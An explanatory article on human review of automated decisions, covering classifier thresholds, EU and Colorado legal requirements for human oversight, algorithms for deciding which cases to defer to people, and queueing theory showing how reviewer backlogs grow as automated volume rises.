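# Human-in-the-loop review of AI decisions: limits of throughput and language coverage

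## What human review of an automated decision is, and where it takes place

Human review of an automated decision means that a person examines what an automated system has recommended or decided and can change it. This is often called "human in the loop". Banks use it for credit applications, insurers for claims, employers for ranked lists of candidates, and social media platforms for posts that may break their rules. Reviewers have many job titles, including moderator, claims doctor, code maintainer and investigator.

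Organisations automate decisions because they have more cases than their staff could read, and then they ask some of the same staff to check the results. Nobody expects these reviewers to check every case carefully, so the value of their review depends largely on which cases reach them, when, and what they can still do about each one.

### From a score to an outcome

Suppose someone posts what looks like a threat on a social network. A classifier, a model that has learned from past examples to sort items into categories, gives the post a score, say between 0 and 1. The score is higher the more the post resembles earlier posts that moderators took down. It has no effect until the platform chooses a threshold, the score above or below which a post goes to a person. The platform may well choose two, so that software, for example, removes anything above 0.95 at once, leaves up anything below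 0.60, and sends the rest to reviewers.

The post scores 0.80, so it joins the queue of items waiting for a reviewer. Eventually a reviewer opens it, reads the thread around it, finds that the "threat" is a line from a song, and leaves the post up. If the post had scored 0.96, the system would have removed it before anyone looked at it, and the author would have had to appeal to get a person to review it.

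X, formerly Twitter, described a similar process in one of its older transparency reports for the European Union. Models and heuristics flag posts. The heuristics are simple patterns of words or behaviour that let the company react quickly to new kinds of abuse. Depending on the model's past accuracy, either a reviewer checks the flagged post before anything happens or software acts alone. Reviewers handle reports of illegal content in tiers. The first tier checks the post against the company's rules and, if it breaks none, against local law. Doubtful cases go on for a second or third opinion, then to policy and legal specialists, and a few reach the in-house lawyers.

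A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an item it flags wrongly, like the song lyric, and a false negative is an item it should have flagged but didn't. Two ratios measure how common these errors are. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, and recall is the share of items deserving a flag that received one.

In a hypothetical example of this trade-off, a platform receives a million posts in a day, 1,000 of them real threats, and tries two thresholds for sending posts to reviewers.

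| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 1,800 | 800 |
| Real threats among them | 900 | 700 |
| False positives | 900 | 100 |
| False negatives | 100 | 300 |
| Precision | 50% | 87.5% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |

With the lower threshold, half of the posts reviewers open are harmless, even though the model wrongly flags only 900 of 999,000 harmless posts, fewer than one in a thousand. When violations are rare, even a tiny error rate on harmless posts can put as many of them in the queue as real violations. At a minute per post, the higher threshold cuts review time from 30 hours a day to about 13, but 200 more threats never reach a reviewer.

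False negatives are also much harder to count, because reviewers find false positives as they work through the queue, but missed threats never enter it. Before launching a new automation, X had reviewers check each item in a test sample to confirm its precision. Such a check on flagged posts cannot measure recall, which requires someone to review posts the model did not flag. X's moderators did some of this in sweeps for high-priority categories and around elections.

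### Four places where a person can stand

The most demanding arrangement requires a person to approve the system's recommendation before anything happens. The reviewer sees the item, the recommendation and often the score, and can still choose any outcome. However, every case has to wait for review, including the easy ones. Who the delay harms depends on the action. If the system recommends removing a threatening post, people can still see the post until a reviewer approves its removal. If it recommends cancelling someone's benefits, the recipient keeps getting paid during the review, at the agency's cost.

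Escalating only uncertain cases reduces the number that people have to review. The system decides the items it scores as clear and passes the rest to a person, a step that researchers call deferral. The reviewer has the same powers as an approver but gets only a small and unusually difficult selection of cases, and does not see the errors that the system makes with high confidence. Delay hurts fewer people because fewer cases wait for review, but the platform still has to decide whether to leave a post up or hide it in the meantime, and either choice will be wrong for some posts.

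A person can also review decisions after they have taken effect, checking either a random sample or a group that looks suspicious. X monitored its automations for sudden jumps or drops in volume and for changes in how often complaints led to a reversal, and engineers re-examined the automation when they found one. Reversing an individual decision at this stage may come too late to help anybody, but the reviewer can still change the system by moving the threshold, retraining the model or switching it off. Delay does a different kind of harm here, because a faulty rule keeps producing the same mistake until somebody notices.

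The last place for human review is an appeal by the person affected. The reviewer may then hear that person's account, which neither the system nor an earlier reviewer had. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives an example. A property manager's system predicts that a tenant will not pay rent, and the manager declines to renew the lease. The tenant requests the data and finds a list of rental violations, with no mention that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the system again would not help because it would still lack that fact, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. In a variant of the example, the data correctly show that the tenant has no violations and has always paid on time, but the system still predicts nonpayment. The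 reviewer should then suspect the system and have someone audit it.

An appeal reviewer can usually change only the one decision, and sees only the cases of people who knew they could complain and did. Successful appeals are therefore a poor measure of error, although X presented them as its indicator of accuracy. Nearly all the harm from delay falls on the affected person. A tenant who wins after the lease has run out may gain very little, which is why the Colorado draft required companies to pause the adverse outcome during the review "where possible".

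Organisations describe all four as human oversight, but approving every decision is a different job from supervising a system that acts alone, which some writers call "human on the loop". When an approver falls behind, the system has to wait, whereas a supervised system carries on and its decisions stand unless somebody steps in. The approver looks at cases one by one, while the supervisor mostly looks at totals, complaint rates and occasional examples, and can stop the system. Under approval, the number of decisions in a day cannot exceed the number that reviewers can approve, with or without careful examination. Supervision has no such limit, so organisations tend to adopt it as volumes grow, and most of the laws below allow them to.

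### When the law requires a person

In the European Union, the general rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Of the four places for review, Article 22 pushes organisations towards approval before the action, or towards appeal if they still automate the decision fully.

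Whether the article applies then depends on the word "solely". Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a token gesture, such as a clerk clicking "confirm" under each score, does not count as human involvement. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that computes how likely people are to repay and supplies the result to lenders. A loan applicant whom a lender had turned down wanted details of the score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that computing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Had the Court accepted SCHUFA's view, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, because the agency would have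 owed none and the lender could not give one. The judgment does not define how heavily a lender must rely on the score, so a lender whose staff occasionally depart from it cannot be sure whether the ruling applies.

The main European law covering the flagged post is the Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that platforms must send the author a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a post. Article 20 of the Act also gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform left up have the same right, so appeals can cover false negatives too. Small companies are exempt. The platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely on automated means alone. This duty applies only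 to the appeal, and software may carry out the original removal with nobody involved. "Supervision" probably doesn't require a person to read each complaint in full, and how much less would satisfy a regulator is open to argument.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. These systems include many tools for hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. These rules don't require a person to approve every output, and a supervisor with a working stop button can satisfy most of them. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd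 against a list, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows some exemptions from this requirement for police and border authorities.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date of Article 14 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Anyone who relies on the article will therefore need the current version of the Act to confirm the date.

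### Colorado's presumption

Colorado takes a different view of what a human step proves. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* became law in May 2026, replacing a 2024 AI act that never took effect, and its duties start on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It excludes content moderation, so it would not cover the post with the song lyric. The duties apply when an automated output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. After a refusal, or an offer on much worse terms, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and can request "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

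It is hard to tell whether a score influenced a recruiter who also read the file. The Colorado Attorney General's office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026 and asked for comments on how to define material influence, the law firm Ogletree (2026) reported. The draft offered two standards. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), both presumed influence but allowed a company to rebut that presumption, and they differed mainly in how hard the rebuttal would be. Comments closed on 26 October, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, and the office adopted the rules on 19 November.

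The adopted rules kept the presumption. Staney (2026) quotes the wording in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter on hiring. The state presumes that an AI output materially influenced a decision if the output is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the company reviewed it before or during the decision. In one example in the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the company can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. A company whose manager simply picks whoever the software ranked first, and checks nothing more, has no such evidence to offer.

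Colorado's law reverses the usual incentive to add human review. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision with a real human step falls outside the rule. California's regulations, which also apply from 1 January 2027, work in much the same way. They cover only systems that make a significant decision without human involvement, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026), and a reviewer who passes a three-part test counts as involvement. In Colorado, by contrast, a reviewer who has looked at the score brings the decision under the law, and the company has to produce evidence to get it out.

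Business groups dislike this presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, urged the state to narrow it to the standard in the statute. The complaint has some merit, since the statute requires that the output affect the outcome, and a manager can glance at a number and ignore it. But only the company is in a position to know what its manager looked at, and a rejected candidate could hardly prove it.

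The rules have limited force for now. Staney notes that they are adopted but not yet final, that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and that companies get 60 days to correct a violation. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The state has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this does not bind it later.

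### Time, competence and authority

A reviewer can fail for lack of minutes, lack of knowledge or lack of power to disagree. The laws cover these three unevenly.

| Legal text | Time to review | Competence | Authority to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Only in the authorities' guidelines | Only in the authorities' guidelines |
| DSA, Article 20 | No | "Appropriately qualified staff" | Not spelled out |
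| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | Yes, with training | Yes |
| California regulations | Not in the three-part test | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Yes |
| Colorado statute | No | Must have training for the review | Yes, to approve, modify or override |
| Colorado rules, to rebut the presumption | "The time reasonably necessary" | Subject-matter expertise | Yes, to conduct an independent review |

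Only the last row mentions review time, as evidence a company may offer to escape the law rather than as a minimum for every review. Any time limits in the other texts protect the person waiting. Under the adopted Colorado rules, a company must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. These deadlines are sensible for a tenant or a job applicant, but if requests double and the number of reviewers doesn't, reviewers must spend less time on each case to meet them.

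The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would have required companies to record the reviewer's identity and training, the evidence the reviewer had, timestamps for the review, and a written justification. An investigator could have used the timestamps to see roughly how long each review took. The reviewer had to be free from pressure by upper management and, "whenever feasible", could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Companies also could not use automated decision tools to assist in the review. Staney reports that this last rule is in the adopted text. It limits capacity by ruling out the most obvious way to get through more reviews with the same people.

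The Colorado texts also treat disagreement with the system as evidence of meaningful review, which deserves some suspicion. In the draft, a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful", and under the adopted rules a company can support its rebuttal by showing a decision that went against the system's output. Reviewers who never disagree with a machine are a bad sign, but a company with an accurate system will have fewer honest reversals to show than one with a poor system. The override rate (the share of automated recommendations that reviewers change) therefore means little unless the system's error rate is also known.

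The other is the escape clause. Under the draft, whether a review was "commercially reasonable" depended on the harm to the person, whether anyone could undo it, the company's size and capacity, the marginal cost of the review and "the availability of qualified reviewers". The company would have to prove its case with specific evidence, and the draft presumed that review was reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. In all other cases, a shortage of reviewers would count as a reason for not providing a review. The draft also allowed some reviews without a fresh look at the underlying evidence. In one example, a shop's system refuses a customer a store card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the system worked as designed and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off. The statute, however, defines meaningful review as one in which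 the reviewer "considers relevant, available primary evidence".

Rules on human review address language even less than time. The Colorado General Assembly required that notices be reasonably accessible to people with limited English, but its definition of a meaningful review does not require the reviewer to be able to read what the person has written. The DSA comes closer by requiring the largest platforms to publish the qualifications and linguistic expertise of their moderation teams, in reports that the European Commission expects at least every six months. Because this is only a duty to disclose, a platform with a single moderator for a language can comply by reporting that it has one.

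## How a system chooses which cases a person sees

The laws above set requirements for reviewers but mostly let organisations choose which cases reviewers see. People affected by a decision can send it to a reviewer by appealing. Otherwise, a rule in the software usually selects the cases, and when reviewers are scarce, the quality of that rule matters about as much as that of the reviewers.

### Setting a threshold

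The simplest rule sends a case to a person whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The idea dates to work by C. K. Chow in 1970, and it takes little compute because it needs only one number per case. But a model isn't necessarily right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. If it is, the model is "calibrated". If it is right only 70% of the time, a threshold that looks cautious will let through a lot of errors.

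An organisation can check a model by having experts grade a sample of its output. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, turn this into a procedure for a common set-up in which one AI model writes an answer, another scores it, and the first may revise it over several rounds. The organisation has to choose a passing score and a maximum number of attempts. Lowering the passing score or allowing more attempts never reduces the share of answers released without review, but it can raise or lower the error rate among those answers, so the organisation cannot choose these settings from the scores alone.

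The procedure runs pilot tasks, each with a randomly chosen passing score, and experts grade every answer that passes. For each combination of passing score and attempt limit, a statistical test then checks whether so few errors would be surprising if the true error rate were at the organisation's limit. The organisation uses whichever combination releases the most answers among those that pass this test. With a 5% error limit and 95% confidence, 59 graded answers without an error would be enough to approve a single combination, but testing many combinations at once takes more.

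On questions about financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as expert grades accumulated, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Experts still had to handle about three quarters of the tasks. Rules of thumb that released an answer after consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

### Weighing the error against the review

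A single error limit treats all errors as equally bad. A better rule compares what a review is likely to save with what it costs. A case should go to a person when

(chance the model is wrong) × (chance the reviewer catches it) × (cost of the error) > cost of the review.

Suppose a reviewer catches every error, a review costs $0.50 and an error costs $20. A case with a 1% chance of error is not worth reviewing, because the review would save only $0.20 on average. The average saving equals the cost of the review when the chance of error is 2.5%, so that is the cut-off for sending a case to a reviewer.

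This assumes that a reviewer is available. If the team is fully occupied, each new review displaces another, and the value of the displaced review is part of the cost. Suppose the displaced case had a 10% chance of error. Reviewing it would have saved $2.00 on average and cost $0.50, for a net value of $1.50. Adding that $1.50 to the new review's own $0.50 brings its effective cost to $2.00, which raises the cut-off to 10%. A new case should therefore get the reviewer's time only if it is riskier than the least risky case the team can still fit in.

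| Cut-off for the chance of error | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have spare time | 2.5% | 5% |
| Each review displaces one worth $1.50 | 10% | 20% |

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove how best to divide tasks among people and models that each have a fixed share of the work. For each task, the system takes the expected accuracy of each person or model, subtracts an amount for using up their capacity, and assigns the task to whoever has the highest result. Economists call this amount a shadow price. Each person or model has one shadow price for all tasks, set so that each gets the right share of the work.

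The cost rule can reverse the order that a confidence threshold would give. A $0.50 review is not worthwhile for a spam decision with a 30% chance of error if a mistake costs $1. It is worthwhile for a possible death threat with only a 0.5% chance of error if a mistake costs $1,000. However, someone has to put a dollar figure on the harm of a missed threat, and the rule doesn't include a way to do that.

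Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, which the simple formula leaves out. If a reviewer gets 5% of all cases wrong, whatever the model recommended, and either kind of error costs $20, each review adds an expected $1.00 in errors to its $0.50 cost. This raises the cut-off from 2.5% to 7.5%, even when reviewers have time to spare. Below 7.5%, a review costs more than it saves on average.

### Learning where people do better

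A case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for a person. A blurred photograph gives both little information, while a joke that confuses a classifier may be obvious to any reader. A system that uses a confidence threshold sends both cases to a reviewer, but the review is likely to help only with the joke.

David Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer" in 2018. The system learns from past cases both how to classify a case and when to pass it to a person instead. Training penalises the system for its own errors on the cases it decides and for the person's errors on the cases it passes on. The best policy is then to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the model. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 that the mathematical form of the earlier penalty did not reliably lead to that policy, and they supplied one that did. They also argued that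 the model should specialise in the cases it will keep, so its mistakes on deferred cases should not count against it in training.

That specialisation is risky in practice. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that the model will perform worst on the cases it has learned to pass on. If half the team is off sick, the model has to decide those cases anyway. Earlier methods for teams also generally required every expert's opinion on every training case, which hardly any company has. They set no limit on anyone's workload, so if one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, their optimal policy is to send that analyst every case.

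Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, use two separate models and a solver. One model estimates the chance of fraud. The other predicts how likely each analyst is to get a given case right. It learns this from past cases that only one analyst each had reviewed. The solver then divides a batch of cases, such as a day's alerts, among the analysts, looking for the assignment with the fewest costly errors that keeps within the number each analyst can handle that day. Only the solver uses these limits, so the models don't need retraining when the rota changes.

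In tests on synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It did better than a rival deferral method in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random. The simulated analysts' errors followed a formula, so it is hard to know how much of the gain would remain with real people. The method may also give the best analyst the hardest cases, leaving that person with the worst-looking record.

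### When the queue is part of the decision

A daily limit for each analyst doesn't account for how long cases wait. On a social network, a harmful post does damage while it waits for review, and the numbers of posts and reviewers change from hour to hour. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, show that a fixed threshold for sending posts to reviewers can, in the worst case, do as badly as having no reviewers. The exception is a threshold that sends every post to review, but then the queue keeps growing.

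The alternative method decides whether to add each post to the review queue as it arrives. It estimates the harm of leaving the post to the model, which depends on how uncertain the model is and how long people will keep seeing the post. It admits the post only if a scaled version of that harm is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting. Posts that pose modest risks therefore get a review only when few similar posts are waiting.

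The estimate of harm also differs from closeness to the borderline. For example, posts of one kind might all be very slightly harmful, while posts of another kind are mostly harmless but occasionally contain a real threat. The first kind is closer to the borderline, but reviewing it would add little to the model's prediction. In a simulation where staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two, the queue-based rule performed close to an idealised benchmark, and rules that ignored the queue performed much worse.

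Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply similar reasoning to a language model that answers questions with help from human experts. The model answers each question 20 times, and the number of answers that agree serves as its confidence level. How often each level is right is unknown at the start. Their algorithm, KL-PBD, repeats these steps:

1. It adds any newly completed expert reviews to its records. For each confidence level, it then computes the lowest accuracy that is still statistically plausible. With no reviews yet, that figure is zero.
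2. It observes the confidence level of the new answer and the number of questions waiting for an expert.
3. It calculates the full cost of adding one more question to the queue, including the review itself and the extra waiting, for this question and for later ones.
4. It defers the question if the expected cost of an error, based on the cautious accuracy figure, exceeds the cost of deferral. Otherwise it releases the answer and never finds out whether it was right.
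5. When an expert finishes a deferred question, the algorithm learns whether the model's answer was correct, and this goes into the records at the next round.

The experiments assigned a penalty of 1 to an error, 0.25 to a review, and 0.03 per round to each waiting question. In each round, there was a 35% chance that an expert could finish a review. These figures imply that deferring to an idle expert lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of error is above roughly 31%. With four questions already waiting, the cut-off is at least 65%, so the system should release some answers that are more likely wrong than right.

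Saketos and colleagues measure performance by the extra loss compared with a policy that knows every level's accuracy from the start. They prove that, in the worst case, this extra loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the average per question shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

They then ran 100,000 questions from each of three collections, using answer keys in place of experts. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was a reasonable guide to accuracy, a rule that took agreement at face value did about as well as KL-PBD. On medical exam questions, agreement was a much weaker guide, and the same rule had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of a less cautious variant of KL-PBD. Learning from reviews therefore helps mainly when the confidence signal is bad, and an organisation often cannot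 know in advance whether it is. Like those of Lykouris and Weng, the results also assume that experts are always right, and neither method allows for reviewers who make more mistakes as they tire.

### Deferring when more than one answer is plausible

In conformal abstention, the system lists every answer it cannot rule out and passes the case to a person unless exactly one answer is left. To decide what to rule out, it uses past cases with known answers to find the cut-off that would have kept the true answer on the list in, say, 90% of them. It then applies the same cut-off to new cases.

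For example, suppose the cut-off is a probability of 30%. If the model gives a transaction a 10% chance of being fraudulent, only "legitimate" stays on the list, and the system approves it. At 40%, both answers stay, so a person decides. With some cut-offs, it's possible that neither answer stays on the list, which suggests that the case is unlike anything in the past data, and it also goes to a person. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, the 90% holds even if the underlying model is poor, though a poor model leaves two answers on more of the lists.

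The guarantee is only an average over all cases. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) explain in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* that a system can reach 90% overall by keeping the true answer for 96% of common cases and under 1% of rare ones. In fraud detection or medicine, the rare cases are the ones that matter. The remedy is to compute a separate cut-off for each class, so that the system must keep "fraud" on the list for 90% of actual frauds. Across 15 datasets, this raised the share of rare cases that kept their true answer by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

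Even then, the 90% applies to all cases together, and the error rate can be higher among the decisions that the system makes alone. If 800 of 1,000 cases have both possible answers on the list and go to a person, those 800 lists must contain the true answer. All 100 permitted misses could therefore fall among the 200 automated decisions, and half of those would be wrong. Cho and Sun avoid this problem by directly testing the error rate among released answers, which is what an organisation usually wants to know.

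Singh and colleagues also calculate when abstention saves money by dividing the reduction in the cost of automated errors by the number of cases deferred. If deferring 200 cases cuts that cost from $600 to $300, abstention saves money as long as a review costs less than $1.50. This applies the cost rule to a whole batch. But the list of deferred cases doesn't depend on how many reviewers are on shift, so a week of difficult cases can send them far more than they can handle.

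### Errors that never reach a reviewer

All of these methods depend on the system having some sign that it might be wrong, and often it has none. When all 20 of a model's answers to a medical question agreed, the larger of the two main models that Saketos and colleagues tested was right only 79% of the time, and the smaller one 68%. Under the costs in that experiment, even a perfect deferral policy would release every unanimous answer from the larger model without expert review, because a 21% chance of error is below the lowest cut-off of 31%.

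Penalizing errors more heavily would change the cut-off, but it would not separate the wrong unanimous answers from the right ones. The system could catch the wrong ones only by sending every unanimous answer to experts, who would review four correct answers for every error. To do better, it needs information beyond the model's own confidence, such as a check by a different model. Reviewing a random sample would at least show how common these errors are.

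The other failure is that the system can learn the truth only about the cases that people review, and its own rule selects those cases. Researchers call this selective feedback. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the system has no data on videos yet. Text posts stay in view much longer, so reviewing one prevents more harm, and they fill the queue. Even though the rule assumes that reviewing a video could be as useful as the evidence allows, it almost certainly never sends one for review. The system therefore gets no evidence against the videos and leaves them all up.

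Their fix is a second queue that holds at most one post. If it is still unclear whether a type of post is harmful on average, the system puts one such post in this queue, and reviewers take it before anything else. Because the queue is so short, it uses little of their time. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the original rule sent no videos to reviewers, whereas with the extra queue, early reviews showed that videos were mostly harmful. The cautious estimates in KL-PBD serve the same purpose. When Saketos and colleagues replaced them with plain averages, a few lucky early answers could make a confidence level look reliable. The system then stopped deferring questions at that level and never received the reviews that would have corrected the error.

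Both fixes depend on videos being as harmful next month as they are now, and on confidence levels keeping their accuracy. Once the system has enough evidence about a category, it can stop sending those cases to reviewers. If the company then updates the model, or people find a new way to evade it, the errors will appear in cases that nobody reviews. The company can notice them only if reviewers keep checking some of the cases that the rule classifies as safe, which leaves them less time for other cases.

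## Why queues grow when automated volume rises

The number of cases reviewers can check depends partly on how long each case takes and how many hours the reviewers have. Suppose a platform's software sends reviewers 10,000 posts a day and each post takes 30 seconds, for a total of about 83 hours of review. Seventeen reviewers with six productive hours each supply 102 hours. The team's utilisation, the share of available time taken up by incoming work, is therefore 82%.

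If volume rises by 25%, to 12,500 posts a day, reviewing them takes 104 hours. The team can clear only 12,240 posts a day, so the backlog grows by 260 posts every day. After 30 days, 7,800 posts are waiting, and a new one waits nearly two thirds of a working day. Each rise requires only a little more computing for the software, but another 25% rise would make the backlog grow by almost 3,400 posts a day, 13 times as fast.

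### Why waits lengthen before the team is full

Queues form even at 82% utilisation because posts arrive in clumps and reviewers cannot save the idle minutes of a quiet hour for a busy one. If posts arrived at even intervals and each took exactly 30 seconds to review, no post would wait.

Suppose the 10,000 posts normally arrive evenly over the team's six working hours, about 1,670 an hour, and the team can clear 2,040 an hour. If a news event brings 4,000 posts in one hour, 1,960 are still waiting at the end of it. Once arrivals return to normal, the team can clear about 370 of these an hour, so it needs more than five hours to catch up. At 95% utilisation, it could clear only about 100 an hour, and the same backlog would take 19 working hours, or more than three days.

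Waits depend on how much spare time reviewers have, and each equal rise in utilisation removes a larger share of what is left. In the standard formulas, the average wait is proportional to utilisation/(1 − utilisation). This factor is 4 at 80%, 9 at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Raising utilisation from 90% to 95% gets about 6% more work out of the team but roughly doubles the wait.

The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the full average for one reviewer who takes items in order of arrival, when items arrive at random and independently of each other:

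W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S

- W is the average time an item waits before its review starts.
- ρ is utilisation, which equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average review time.
- S is the average review time.
- c² measures how much review times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their average, and it is zero if every review takes equally long.

The table applies the formula to two reviewers who both average 30 seconds per item. One spends exactly 30 seconds on every item, so c² is 0. The other spends 10 seconds on nine items out of ten and 210 seconds on the tenth, so c² is 4.

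| Utilisation | ρ/(1 − ρ) | Average wait, all reviews equal | Average wait, reviews vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 5 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 25 minutes | 2 hours |

Variable review times make the wait five times as long, although both reviewers do the same amount of work. The lecture notes *The M/G/1 system*, named after the technical term for this kind of queue, derive the formula in a way that explains this. A new item has to wait for the rest of the review in progress, if there is one, and then for every item ahead of it. The average number of items ahead equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, a relation known as Little's law. The wait thus appears on both sides of the equation:

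W = ρR + ρW, and so W = ρR/(1 − ρ)

Here R is the average time left on a review that a new item finds in progress. Long reviews raise R disproportionately because an item is more likely to arrive during a long review than during a short one. The 210-second reviews are a tenth of the second reviewer's total but take up 70% of that reviewer's working time. R is therefore 75 seconds for the second reviewer and 15 seconds for the steady one.

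Items wait longer when they arrive in batches, which could happen when a new rule flags all of an account's posts at once. If items reach the steady reviewer ten at a time and utilisation is 90%, an extension of the formula in the same notes gives an average wait of almost 25 minutes, up from about 2.

Items wait much less for a team that shares one queue than for a lone reviewer, because whoever is free takes the next item. At 90% utilisation with moderately variable review times (c² = 1), the average wait is nine review times for one reviewer and about 0.3 for a team of 20. The 17 reviewers at 82% would keep a post waiting only about three seconds if posts arrived at random but at a steady average rate. So for a big team, random variation matters less than bursts and overload. Waits still become long near full utilisation, reaching nearly ten review times for 20 reviewers at 99.5%. Splitting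 a team by language also loses part of the benefit of sharing a queue.

### When missed errors return as work

So far, the review time of an item has been a given. Automation can also change it, in a way that an average conceals. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose tasks people either do by hand or get from an AI system as a draft to check. The draft itself costs almost no human time. Checking it takes r hours, and with probability p(r) the reviewer misses an error, which later costs the team R hours of correction. (This R has nothing to do with the one in the queueing formula.) The average human time per AI task is then

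r + p(r) × (average of R)

Longer checks catch more errors, but with diminishing returns, and even unlimited checking might not catch them all. The model also fits cases where a reviewer approves an automated moderation decision with little scrutiny and it comes back as an appeal.

In their main numerical case, a task done by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation (c² = 0.10). Checking an AI draft takes 30 minutes. Reviewers miss an error in 15% of drafts, and the figures imply that correcting one takes 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The AI route therefore averages 51 minutes per task, a saving of 15%. But most tasks now take half an hour and a few take several hours, which raises c² to 1.25. With the team treated as a single reviewer, the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives these waits:

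| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.9 | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

When a task arrives every two hours, AI shortens the average task but lengthens the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo call this mismatch between task time and waiting time the variance wedge. Near full capacity, AI shortens the wait too, because even a small saving in average task time is large relative to the little spare time left.

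With these numbers, at 0.5 tasks an hour, the longer wait with AI cancels the time it saves on the task itself. Counting both the wait and the work, a task takes 93 minutes from arrival to completion with or without AI, so the person waiting sees no benefit and hardly any harm. Errors that were rarer but took longer to correct would change this. The wait depends on the average of the squared task times, so one ten-hour correction adds far more to it than ten one-hour corrections.

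Their second result concerns how carefully a sensible reviewer checks. From a quick look, the reviewer estimates the probability π that a draft contains an error. A missed error costs K, and an hour of reviewer time costs θ, because everything else in the queue waits an hour longer. This is much like the value of a displaced review in the cost rule for deferral. The reviewer chooses the review time r that minimises

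θr + Kπe^(−κr)

where κ (kappa) measures how quickly checking finds errors. The solution is to skip any draft for which π is below θ/(κK), and to check the others just long enough to bring the remaining chance of an error down to that same level.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workflows with the same number of arrivals, one of which has more drafts that look risky. The riskier drafts need more checking and correction, so utilisation rises from 50% to 62% and the average wait from 45 minutes to 106. Because reviewer time is scarcer, the threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of error now goes through unread. One with a 50% chance gets about 13 minutes of checking instead of 46, and still has a one-in-three chance of being wrong afterwards. Reviewers therefore check each draft less when more of the drafts are bad, even though they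 are not tired, careless or too trusting of the machine.

Whether this is also the right policy depends on K. If K includes only the organisation's own correction time, and the harm falls on a tenant or claimant who never complains, the threshold is too high from the start and congestion raises it further.

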